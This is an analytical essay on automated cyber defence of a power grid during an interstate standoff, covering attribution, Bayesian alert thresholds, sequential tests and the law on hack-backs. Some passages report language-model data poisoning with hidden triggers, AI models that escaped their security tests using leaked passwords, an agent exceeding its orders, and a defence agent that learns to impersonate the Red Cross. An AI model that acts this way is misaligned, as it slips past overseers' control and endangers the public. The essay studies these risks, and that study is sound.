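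Harmless events of this kind were routine on the American side too. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 about sensor readings or changes to the equipment, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Between October 1979 and June 1980, four alarms went up to the next level, which involved senior officers. A piece of rocket falling out of orbit caused one. Another was caused by Soviet missiles fired from a submarine for training, one of which seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The satellites had correctly detected a launch by the expected enemy, but it was not an attack.

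### Who did it

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least eleven unclassified US military computer systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf for possible action against Iraq. National Security Archive (2023) describes the investigation, which the FBI named Solar Sunrise. Some of the traffic came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The intruders reached logistics and accounting systems that the military needed for the deployment. An FBI memo of 18 February, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), mentions that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, warned the president that Saddam Hussein might be responsible, according to CBS News' *A Hack In The Military's Armor*.

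The intruders were two teenagers in California, and an older teenager in Israel was guiding them.

Every fact that pointed to Iraq was accurate. Emirnet served Iraq, the targets mattered to the deployment, and the dates matched. But anyone could route traffic through Emirnet, and the flaw the teenagers exploited was in a widely used operating system. The timing was the weakest evidence, although it probably had the most influence. People also break into military computers in quiet months, when officials are less likely to suspect a foreign government.

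The evidence that solved the case was on other people's computers. Harvard University handed over its logs on 13 February. A private citizen whose machine the intruders had used agreed to stop deleting old records. The government needed a court order for other data, and had to present specific facts to get one. The investigation took about three weeks, with Hamre's staff working around the clock, according to DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*. A language model could read such logs in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the owners' consent or a court order. A defence agent with permission to strike back at the last computer it could trace the attack to might have attacked Harvard or an Emirati internet company.

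Identifying who carried out a cyberattack does not establish whether a government ordered it. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface, describes operations by a Chinese company and a Chinese university as only broadly directed by the state and partly unknown to it. To apply the "overall control" test, an investigator would need to know who planned and coordinated an operation, which network logs do not record. The American and British governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, although they may have spent some of that time deciding whether to do so.

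Interface also warns that other hackers can find and use the access that a state leaves behind in a network. In the grid case, A's intelligence service may be right that B wrote the malware, but a criminal gang or a third state that discovered it may have sent the commands that night. The agent would need separate evidence of who wrote the malware and who sent the commands.

### Spying or preparation for an attack

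Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state. It has broken into the networks of American energy and water companies, among others. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), assesses that the group is seeking positions from which it could disrupt or destroy infrastructure "in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States." TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024) describes a shift in recent years from espionage to this kind of preparation.

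However, investigators mostly saw the group gather information. The Record quotes the agencies' advisory as saying that Volt Typhoon primarily collects information that would help with later physical effects. The conclusion about sabotage is therefore an inference, and official wording varies. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary of the same advisory, says only that the hackers "may be positioning" themselves for disruption.

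The choice of targets is the best argument that the intruders intend later disruption, since a water company holds few secrets that a foreign government would want. A spy might still want to know which bases a utility supplies, or use its network to reach another one, so Interface overstates the case when it says that later disruption is the only possible goal. But these other explanations are less plausible when the same group is found in the networks of many utilities.

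The design of the tools can also reveal a purpose. Interface looks for malware built for industrial equipment, modules that let an operator add data-wiping functions, and a way to activate many copies at once. Volt Typhoon left little of this to examine because it relied on "living off the land", using the administrative tools already installed on the victim's computers. A's agent, by contrast, has malware to examine. Finding that the code can operate circuit breakers would be good evidence of what it is for, but the agent would learn very little if the code can only copy files and run whatever its operator sends. Interface concedes that it is often impossible to tell the two purposes apart, partly because an operator can switch from one to the other during an operation.

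Ben Buchanan's book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) explains that the problem is more than a shortage of data, because intrusions meant to prepare an attack and intrusions meant for defense look much the same at first to the network's owner. A state that wants the option of a cyberattack in wartime has to break in well before the war, because gaining access and learning how a network works take time. A state that wants only to defend itself also has a reason to break into its rival's networks, to learn what the rival's hackers are preparing. A cautious owner assumes the worse motive and breaks into the other side's networks in turn, and the other side then draws the same conclusion.

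The argument is strongest for military and intelligence networks, where a defender can learn about coming attacks. It is weaker for substations, where B would learn nothing about A's hackers. B would have trouble describing its malware there as defensive, though it might say that the malware deters A from attacking B's own grid.

Even if A were certain of the code's purpose, it would not know when B intended to use it. The American assessment of Volt Typhoon describes only what the group would do if a major crisis or conflict arose. A nine-day naval standoff might well count as a major crisis in B's plans, but A cannot tell from the code whether it does.

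### Deliberate deception

An attacker who knows what evidence investigators look for can plant it to make an attack look like someone else's work. This is called a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the malware appeared to match the work of North Korean hackers, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that its makers had forged the match. In October 2020, the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of operations that included this attack.

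A's intelligence service bases its case against B on a resemblance to earlier tools. A third state that would benefit from a clash in the strait could copy those tools, and would choose a week when A was already inclined to suspect B. Forgers make mistakes, and imitating another group's habits over several months is harder than copying its code. But experts need time to find the mistakes, so an agent that responds within seconds is especially easy to fool.

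False signals can also make an attack look like normal operation. Stuxnet replayed recordings of normal readings to the Iranian plant's control system while the centrifuges were failing. An attacker might also send false warnings first so that operators stop believing them. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised this possibility in 1980. They wrote that the officers had recognised that the data were erroneous, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come before it.

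An attacker can also tamper with the data a system learns from. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden trigger in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more useful behaviour might be harder to plant. B has an easier method. A's agent detected the commands because its logs contained no earlier traffic of that kind. If B had sent similar but harmless traffic every week since the spring, the agent would have learned to treat it as normal.

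### Intrusions by AI agents that no state directed

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) uses a standard list of attackers: states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. Nearly all of them want something from the intrusion itself, and investigators rely on that to infer the culprit from the target. The AI models that went outside their security tests in the summer of 2026 do not fit the list well. The closest human cases are ones Lohn mentions in passing, such as the well-meaning insider who makes a damaging error and the amateur who breaks something while probing it.

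Such an intrusion can easily look like a state's work. Logging in with a leaked password, as some of those models did, leaves the same traces as "living off the land", in which intruders use legitimate accounts and the system's own tools. An agent working through a task may also be quick, persistent and active at any hour, which an investigator might otherwise take as signs of a well-funded team. The timing is weak evidence of a state's involvement, because the agent's run can coincide with a naval crisis by chance.

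This question may be faster to settle than most others about attribution. A developer that tests a model normally keeps records of what the model did, so A might have an answer within hours if it can reach the right company at night. A should arrange those contacts in advance. The method fails if a private person is running a downloaded model on rented computers, because then only that person has the records, and they may not know that anything went wrong.

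A state can also lose control of an agent it launched. Interface counts self-spreading malware without a reliable off switch as a loss of control, along with code that operators deploy without understanding it, including code written with generative AI. B might have sent an agent to check its malware without telling it to open the breakers. If the agent opened them anyway, B's denial that it had ordered a blackout would be true, but A could not confirm it that night.

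### Context signals and how they mislead

A's engineers can give the agent some facts about the world outside the network. These facts help most in finding an innocent explanation. They are much less reliable grounds for a stronger response, because in a crisis almost everything seems to confirm an attack.

- **Alert levels.** A rise in the readiness of B's forces may mean that B is about to attack. It may also mean that B has noticed A's forces preparing. After the American false alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with their own, and an official could only hope that their safeguards were as good.
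- **Exercises.** A scheduled exercise can explain unusual traffic or movements, but an attacker can use one as cover. National Security Archive (2018) documents that senior Soviet officials feared in 1983 that NATO would do so. A's own exercises need a place on the list as well, since the attack of 1979 was test data.
- **Diplomatic contacts.** Talks between A and B make an attack somewhat less likely, and a notice from B may explain an event completely. But B's diplomats may not know what its hackers are doing, and a notice helps only if it reaches the people who are watching, which the Norwegian one did not.
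- **Known outages and maintenance.** A repair crew or a failed cable accounts for many alarms. An intruder who has been reading the engineers' email for months knows the maintenance schedule too, and can send the commands during the hours when A's agent expects something odd.

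## How sure the system must be before it acts

A's agent cannot determine at 2:10 a.m. whether an attack has begun, so its designers must decide in advance how probable an attack has to be before the agent responds. They need a way to estimate that probability from alerts and to weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed attack. The grid case uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

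### What an alert is worth

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 events the agent examines is the start of an attack. Statisticians call this rate the prior, or base rate. Suppose also that the agent's detector raises an alert for 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless events. Then 100,000 events would include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless events. The detector would flag 95 of the attacks and 1,998 of the harmless events, so only 95 of its 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5%, would be real.

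Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

People who overestimate the alert are ignoring the base rate. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed how badly a low base rate affects network defence. He imagined a small office network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention well before the share of real alarms fell that low. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators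 lose faith in an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

The problem remained two decades later. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) describes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which data travels. The detector would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, the network's owner would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is close to a worst case, because Erbacher counts single packets and many products classify whole connections. A language model could also sort alerts much faster than a person, but that would not make any single alert more likely to be true.

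More evidence can raise the probability of an attack. The calculation is easiest with odds. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 47.5 (95% divided by 2%), meaning an alert is 47.5 times as likely during an attack as during a harmless event. Multiplying the prior odds by 47.5 gives odds equivalent to the 4.5% probability above. If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alert, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, the agent multiplies by 47.5 again and reaches a probability of about 69%.

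If both alerts come from the same feed, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 4.5%. Most real cases fall between this and full independence. If the second detector has a 50% chance of repeating the first one's mistake whenever the first is wrong, the second alert raises the probability only to about 8%. Software that treats all its inputs as independent would still report 69%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that classifiers that assume independence usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases in the right order.

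Training data can distort the figure as well. Developers often test detectors on data with a far higher share of attacks than real networks have, and Erbacher cites one set in which 40% of the examples were attacks. Elkan derives a correction for a change in the base rate, which holds if attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same. With this correction, a 90% probability from a detector trained on 40% attacks falls to 1.3% on A's network. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, warn that officials may act on a bare "90%" without understanding where it came from. They want the system to list the evidence behind its estimate. For A's agent, that list should include the base rate.

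### From a probability to an action

Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *M* the cost of missing a real attack. If the agent acts, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Only the ratio of the harms from the two errors matters, so A does not have to value either error in money. The rule can also justify acting when an attack is improbable. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

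Suppose that failing to isolate a substation during an attack is 30 times as bad as isolating it needlessly. The system should then isolate the substation if the probability of an attack is above 1/31, or about 3%. For disrupting computers abroad, suppose a mistaken strike is 10 times as bad as failing to make a justified one, partly because A can still protect itself by isolating substations. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 91%. One alert, which gives a probability of 4.5%, therefore justifies isolation, but even two independent alerts, which give 69%, do not justify disrupting computers abroad.

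The losses are easy to get wrong because people measure them from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used dataset on bank loans. Its cost table included a charge for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. Similarly, isolation means the engineers lose remote control whether or not the attack is real. If that loss counts as 1 unit and a blackout as 31, the loss from missing an attack is the difference, 30.

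This also assumes that isolation always works. If it stops only half of attacks, the threshold rises to about 6.5%, and one alert no longer justifies isolation. A's engineers should therefore find out how often isolation works before they debate small differences in the detector's error rate.

A third independent alert would raise the probability of an attack to 99%, which is above the threshold for a strike. But the alerts concern only whether an attack is under way. If the agent is 80% sure that the foreign server belongs to the attacker, the chance that a strike would hit the right target cannot exceed 80%, however many alerts arrive from A's own network. The agent would also need the defence minister's order.

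### When to wait for more evidence

Besides acting or not acting, the system can wait and look again. Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds for the probability of disease instead of one. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and order the test only between them, where its result could change the decision.

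Suppose that before isolating, the agent can run a free second check that is as good as the first detector and independent of it, but there is a 10% chance that a real attack will do its damage before the result arrives. With the costs above, the agent should do nothing if the probability of a real attack is below about 0.08%, isolate at once if it is above about 18%, and run the check in between. After one alert the probability is 4.5%, so the agent should check first, even though isolating is better than ignoring the alert under the single threshold.

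Waiting becomes less attractive if the attack is faster. At 4.5%, the check is worthwhile unless a real attack would have more than about a two-thirds chance of landing before the result arrives. The chance is probably above that threshold when an agent has just seen a command to open the breakers, but usually below it when the agent has found dormant malware. Isolation also makes waiting before a strike less harmful, because the attacker can do less while A investigates.

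*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies similar reasoning to company networks. Acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but a company that ignores them all gets no benefit from its detector. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to both.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the choice between warning and waiting for American naval analysts before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. From 27 November the analysts picked up no radio signals from Japan's aircraft carriers and concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. But a fleet crossing the open ocean to attack Hawaii would also have kept silent. Every half-day, the model updates the probability of an attack on each possible target and compares the expected harm from issuing an alert now with that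 from waiting. It also accounts for the two days that the researchers assume the forces in Hawaii needed to prepare, since a later warning would have been useless.

In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an alert for Hawaii is the better choice on 2 December, when the probability of an attack was too small to show on their graph. Even on 6 December, the estimated chance of an attack there within a week was only 2.5%. The alert is justified because they treated a missed attack on Hawaii as 100,000 times worse than an alert, a weighting they admit rests only on their own sense of history. A low threshold was reasonable for sending ships to sea, which is closer to isolating a substation than to attacking a server. But they also assumed that the attack would come eventually, so an alert in their model can be premature but never false. A cannot assume that its standoff with B will end in an attack.

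### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a general method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. In Wald's test, the system multiplies the likelihood ratios as the observations arrive and compares the product with two bounds. If the product reaches the upper bound, the system concludes that an attack is under way. If it falls to the lower bound, the system treats the event as harmless. Otherwise it takes another observation.

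A can calculate the upper bound from the prior and the costs:

upper bound = (*F* / *M*) × (1 − prior) / prior

The product must exceed about 33 for isolation and 9,990 for a strike. It is 47.5 after the first alert, 2,256 after the second and about 107,000 after the third. As before, one alert is enough for isolation and three are needed for a strike.

The upper bound also limits the rate of false alarms. An inequality in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* implies that with an upper bound of 9,990, at most 1 in 9,990 harmless episodes will ever lead the agent to conclude that it is under attack. This holds even if A's prior is badly wrong, but it requires accurate likelihood ratios, which A has to estimate from past attacks and exercises. Likewise, if A sets the lower bound at 1/20, the agent will dismiss at most 5% of real attacks.

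Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the event is an attack or harmless. It often needs half as many observations as a fixed-length test, or fewer, which matters to an agent that may have only seconds.

But the proof applies to a choice between two exactly specified possibilities. If the truth is somewhere between them, Wald's test can take longer than one with a fixed number of observations. For example, B might have sent the commands to check the malware while keeping the option to attack, depending on what the ships do next. The test also has no deadline, so B could mix suspicious commands with harmless ones to keep the product between the bounds until the breakers open. A should therefore set a time limit, after which the agent takes the mildest protective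 step available.

### When nobody knows the prior

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the least reliable number in the calculation, because a company can count ordinary intrusions but has no comparable record of neighbouring states starting a war by switching off its power. Deeks and colleagues point out that states have widely recognised relatively few incidents since 1945 as armed attacks, and that these differ so much that one may be no guide to another. They suggest that states may have to postpone algorithms that predict such attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes the same difficulty in missile warning, where so little evidence exists that the probabilities may be "fuzzy".

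A can at least try a range of priors and see whether the decision changes.

| Prior | After one alert | After two independent alerts | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% | 91.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 69% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 96% | 99.9% |

Two alerts are not enough to reach the 91% threshold for a strike if the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, but they are enough if it is 1 in 100. The lowest prior at which they suffice is about 1 in 227. Nine days of confrontation at sea could easily persuade an official to raise the prior that far, and the agent would then be allowed to strike on evidence that would have been inadequate two weeks earlier.

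A sensible rule is to let the agent take a mild, reversible step if any reasonable prior justifies it, and a harmful step only if every reasonable prior does. Under this rule, one alert could still lead to isolation, but a strike would need three. Someone has to decide which priors are reasonable, though. If the range extended down to 1 in 100,000, three alerts would give a probability of only about 52% at that prior.

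A crisis can also change the detector's error rate. During a standoff, A's own staff run more security tests, and B's spies probably do more reconnaissance. If this doubles the rate of false alarms while the danger of attack also doubles, an alert is almost exactly as likely to indicate a real attack as it was in quiet times. Officials who raise the prior because of the crisis should therefore check whether false alarms have become more common too.

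### Who decides what the errors cost

How much harm to assign to each kind of error is a political judgment, though the formula can make it look like a measurement. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a state considering force before an attack could estimate how much damage it might suffer if it waits, how much it would cause if it acts unnecessarily, and how much its enemy would cause in response. They note that health officials routinely weigh false positives against false negatives, but doubt that leaders deciding whether to go to war do anything as detailed. They also suggest that states decide in advance what error rates they will accept.

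Ministers may find it easier to choose thresholds if the engineers ask about concrete outcomes instead of abstract harms. The energy minister could say how many needless isolations would be acceptable to prevent one blackout. An answer of 30 gives the 3% threshold. The defence minister could consider that when the system is exactly 91% sure, about one strike in eleven would hit someone who had not attacked. A minister who finds that intolerable should choose a higher threshold. In both cases, a named person makes the choice and can be held accountable for it.

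The formula can give absurd results when one error is rated far worse than the other. Suppose a minister says that missing the start of a war would be 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken strike. The threshold falls to just under 0.1%, slightly below the prior of 1 in 1,000, so under the formula the agent should attack the foreign server even without an alert.

The minister overlooks that a mistaken strike could also start a war. If it has a 10% chance of starting one, and a justified strike would reduce the chance of war by 1 percentage point, the ratio is 10 to 1 and the threshold is 91%. The harm of the war appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels out, so A no longer has to agree on how bad the war would be. A still has to estimate the two chances, with hardly more evidence than it has for the prior.

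Ministers are accountable to A's voters, but many of the people a mistaken strike would harm live in B or in third countries, and A's government could give their losses little weight. The right ratio may also change overnight, for example if the hospital's generators are under repair, and a figure that ministers signed in the spring would not reflect that.

### Staying just below the threshold

An adversary who knows the threshold can keep each step just below it, a method usually called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have made his rivals discard ever-larger parts of their own parties, "like slices of salami".

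In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling uses a child to illustrate how a commitment can be tested in small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States do the same when they send a patrol over a border, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise send a larger one and treat the first as a precedent. Schelling observes that every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, since no country goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across the line.

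An agent that judges each incident separately is easy to exploit in this way. Suppose that every month B does something on A's network that is twice as likely if B is preparing an attack as if it is not. One such act raises the probability that B is preparing an attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, far below the threshold for isolation. If the agent carries the evidence forward from each act to the next, the probability reaches about 6% with the sixth act, which is above the threshold, and about 51% with the tenth.

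B could respond by behaving well for a few months to bring the total down. The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control, limits this tactic. It adds up departures from normal but stops the total from falling below zero, so B cannot store up good behaviour to offset later departures. However, a run of harmless oddities will eventually push the total over any limit.

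Accumulated evidence can also suggest that B is running a campaign without establishing that tonight's command is an attack. It can justify closer monitoring, stricter isolation or a report to ministers, but it gives much less support to a strike, because B may intend to continue its small steps for years and never start a war. A also has to add up the damage. If B disables one minor substation a month, each loss may be too small to justify a response, but A will have lost twelve substations after a year.

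Keeping the threshold secret helps only until B works it out by probing. Schelling suggested that a country can make loopholes less inviting by sometimes reacting, unpredictably, when it does not have to. A could do this by having the agent isolate a few substations at random after events below the threshold, so that B could never be sure a small step was safe. Random strikes on foreign computers, however, would be reckless, because A would be choosing to attack on evidence it considers inadequate, and B could not tell a random strike from the start of a war.

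If the threshold is known, someone may also be tempted to push A's agent over it. Deeks and colleagues describe an attacker who attacks through a third state's computers, perhaps those that run its critical infrastructure, so that the victim's automated reply damages that state and draws it into a war. The attacker could add faked communications, forged video and many automated social media accounts to raise the victim's estimate of the threat. Each signal might look independent, so the agent would multiply the odds each time. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on one another as a single source, and A's agent should do the same with any group of signals that one forger could have produced.

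## Which responses a machine may take on its own

A probability threshold is useful only once A has decided which response it allows. At 2:10 a.m. the defence agent could do anything from writing a log entry to disabling a server abroad. These responses differ in where they take effect, whether A can undo them and how they look to B.

| Response | Where the effects fall | Can A undo it? | How it may look to B |
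|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and alerting | A's records and staff | There is nothing to undo | B will not notice |
| Blocking traffic, locking accounts | A's network | Yes, within minutes | Routine security |
| Isolating substations | A's grid, possibly a neighbour's | Usually within hours, unless the power fails first | Routine for one or two; for many, perhaps preparation for war |
| Deleting the malware | A's workstations | No | A has found the malware |
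| Setting up decoys | A's network | Yes | Nothing, until B recognises them |
| Tracing the commands into foreign computers | B or a third country | Only partly, since B may keep a record | Spying, or the first stage of an attack |
| Disrupting foreign computers | B or a third country, and anyone who relies on those computers | Sometimes | An attack |
| Physical force | People and equipment | No | An attack |

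The table lists responses roughly from mild to severe, but a response can be mild in one column and severe in another. Deleting the malware affects only A's workstations, but it is permanent. Tracing the commands may damage nothing, but it means breaking into foreign computers, which is what A accuses B of doing. Engineers who ranked responses by damage alone would rank tracing as milder than isolation, which could be a serious mistake during a standoff.

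### Defence at home

International law leaves A largely free to automate the defence of its own network. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, gives two reasons: a firewall that drops foreign traffic has no effect inside another state, and a state has sovereign power over the computer infrastructure on its territory. Both reasons hold whether a person or a program decides what to drop, so the limits on automating this defence come mostly from its practical drawbacks.

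Logging can be fully automatic, though A's privacy law may restrict what the agent records, and staff soon ignore alerts if most of them are false. Blocking can also be automatic. The usual problem is that the agent locks out a contractor or an engineer who is trying to help, so each block should expire after an hour or so unless somebody renews it. A should also list the connections the agent may never cut, such as the line its grid controllers use to talk to neighbouring countries.

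Deleting the malware calls for more caution. It destroys evidence that A may need to convince its allies, and it alerts B's operators that A has found them, which could prompt them to use any other access they have. An engineer should decide after the agent has copied the malware, unless the malware is already operating the breakers. Haataja describes a more independent agent, proposed by a NATO research group in 2019, that would find and destroy malware mostly by itself. It was meant for settings such as a drone that has lost contact with its base, whereas an agent in a substation can usually reach an engineer.

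A decoy is a fake system that draws an intruder away from the real one. It takes few resources to run once A's engineers have built it, and it may reveal whether the intruder intends sabotage, which cannot be learned from the malware's code. If the intruder tries to open the breakers of an imitation substation, A has good evidence of sabotage without losing any power. The agent can switch on decoys by itself if people have approved what the decoys imitate.

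### How mild measures can do harm

A substation isolated from the control network keeps running on its local controls and protection relays. But if a power line fails in the meantime, the control room cannot redirect the current through that substation. Other lines may then overload, causing their relays to disconnect them and the outage to spread. In August 2003 a software fault, not an attack, silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room for more than an hour. The operators did not realise that lines were failing, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

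Shutting down a system as a precaution can also do more damage than the intruder has done. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to contain the attack, although it had no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls. It restarted the pipeline after five days, when many filling stations in the south-east had already run dry.

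A should therefore base the agent's limit on which substations the grid can do without, not just on how many the agent isolates, because losing two that back each other up matters more than losing five that do not. The agent should need an engineer's approval before it isolates both substations in such a pair, or any substation whose loss could leave a hospital running on its generators.

Haataja's legal argument for defence at home covers measures whose effects stay within the country, but electricity grids cross borders. If A disturbed the supply in a neutral neighbour by isolating its own substations, it could no longer rely on that argument alone.

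A sudden shutdown may also frighten B. A state about to attack would first protect itself against retaliation, so B's officers might wonder why substations around A's naval base had disconnected from the network in the middle of the night. They would probably notice quickly, because their malware there would stop responding. Intelligence services have drawn alarming conclusions from much less. In the early 1980s the KGB told its officers in the West to look for signs of a coming nuclear attack, including blood-donation drives and lights on late in government buildings.

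A can make isolation less alarming by doing it often. If the grid company isolates a few substations for practice every month, and says so publicly, B can infer very little from one more isolation. Engineers would also learn what breaks when they lose remote control. Practice would not help much if the agent cut off half the country at once, because B's officers or automated systems might respond before anyone could explain.

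### Decoys that imitate protected organisations

In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese argue that a defence agent could learn to pose as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Developers might train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward, and reward it for reducing the number of successful attacks. Its data may show that attackers hit the ICRC's systems less often than others. If the agent can also build decoys, it may find, without anyone suggesting it, that making a military network look like the ICRC's keeps a law-abiding enemy away.

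In war, the law forbids any improper use of the Red Cross emblem, whether or not it deceives anyone. If an automated agent misused the emblem, the state that deployed it could not excuse itself by saying that it never intended this. Kwik and Wiese think it probably makes no difference if the agent deceives only the enemy's software. A fake website that shows the red cross clearly counts as using the emblem, but it is debatable whether an imitated domain name or internet address does. Disguising a military network as an ordinary civilian one seems permissible for pure defence, because the ban on feigning civilian status mainly concerns tricks used to kill, injure or capture.

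Kwik and Wiese offer no example of an agent that has done this, and their argument depends on a particular combination of reward, data and freedom to build decoys. But the harm could be serious, since attackers who suspect that Red Cross systems are fake have less reason to spare real ones. Kwik and Wiese suggest further training to teach the agent which names, signs and addresses it must not copy. They also want protected organisations to adopt identifiers that are hard to forge, such as the cryptographic emblem the ICRC has been testing.

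For A, a fixed check on every decoy before it goes live would be simpler and easier to inspect than further training. The check should apply whether or not hostilities have begun, because the Geneva Conventions restrict use of the emblem in peacetime too.

### "Chaos" and effects in another state

Haataja's main example is Chaos, a program that acts across borders. He bases it on Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programs in that contest repaired flaws in their own software and attacked flaws in their rivals' without human help.

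In the hypothetical case, a state also called A uses Chaos to protect its government networks and critical infrastructure. Chaos can detect and block hostile traffic. It can also trace an operation to its source and disrupt the computers behind it, with no person in control at the time. When state B attacks and blocking the traffic is not enough, Chaos causes effects in B.

Whether Chaos's response is lawful depends mostly on its effects. If Chaos only traces the attack to find out who is responsible, Haataja thinks few states would call this a breach of B's sovereignty, although the positions of France and Iran suggest that any unauthorised entry would be one. If Chaos disrupts computers in B or does limited physical damage, a breach is more likely. If the physical damage is significant, A has probably also used force unlawfully.

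A can break the law without intending to. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, holds that only the state's act matters unless the rule in question requires a particular state of mind. The rules on force and sovereignty don't require one. So if a programming error led Chaos to wreck a pumping station in B, A could have used force unlawfully even though nobody in A had chosen the target.

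The rule against intervention is different because coercion presupposes an intention to coerce. Haataja would look for that intention in A's reasons for designing and using Chaos, not in its technical effects alone.

Stuxnet illustrates the same distinction. The worm spread to computers outside Iran but did no damage there. If it had also wrecked equipment in those countries, its makers would have used force against them by accident. So if A explained a strike as a malfunction, B might accept the explanation and agree that no armed conflict had begun, but A would still owe reparation.

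#### The judgments that cannot be coded

A could try to justify Chaos's use of force as self-defence. Before responding, Chaos would have to establish that B carried out the operation, both in fact and under the rules on when a state is responsible for the acts of others. It would have to assess the damage, both to computers and in the physical world, and decide whether it amounted to an armed attack. It would also have to determine that blocking the traffic could not end the attack and that peaceful means, such as negotiation, were unavailable. Any response would have to be proportionate.

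Engineers could program some of this in advance, including technical checks such as whether a block has stopped the traffic. But Haataja argues that other parts, especially deciding that an operation is an armed attack, involve political and strategic factors that cannot be coded. Governments make that decision within the law, but they also consider their relations with the other state and the consequences of calling the operation an armed attack.

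Language models somewhat weaken the argument about coding, because they can take in a description of a political situation that no one has reduced to rules. The problem of authority remains, because even if a model gave a sensible opinion on whether B had attacked A, A's government would still not have decided the matter. Haataja accepts that a necessary and proportionate response might in principle be lawful if a state had authorised Chaos to make these assessments and Chaos could make them. He objects mainly because of the likelihood of error.

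Haataja's second version of the example closely resembles the grid case. During a period of tension, Chaos finds malware from B that could shut down power grids or open dam floodgates. Haataja calls automatic self-defence against such a threat "extremely problematic". Chaos would have to estimate how likely particular effects were, given relations between the two states. Necessity would be especially hard to show, since A could delete the malware instead.

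Haataja concludes that an automated hack-back, which breaks into the computers from which an attack seems to come, is harder to keep lawful than an automated attack. Planners usually build an offensive tool for a known target and can study its likely effects beforehand, whereas a hack-back has to respond to whatever attack arrives. The difference shrinks if an AI system chooses its own method of attack, because the effects are then harder to predict as well.

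### Countermeasures

Most intrusions fall well below an armed attack, so a government that hacked back would be more likely to call it a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, but that the law excuses because that state broke the law first. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a countermeasure may not involve force and must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, not to punish it.

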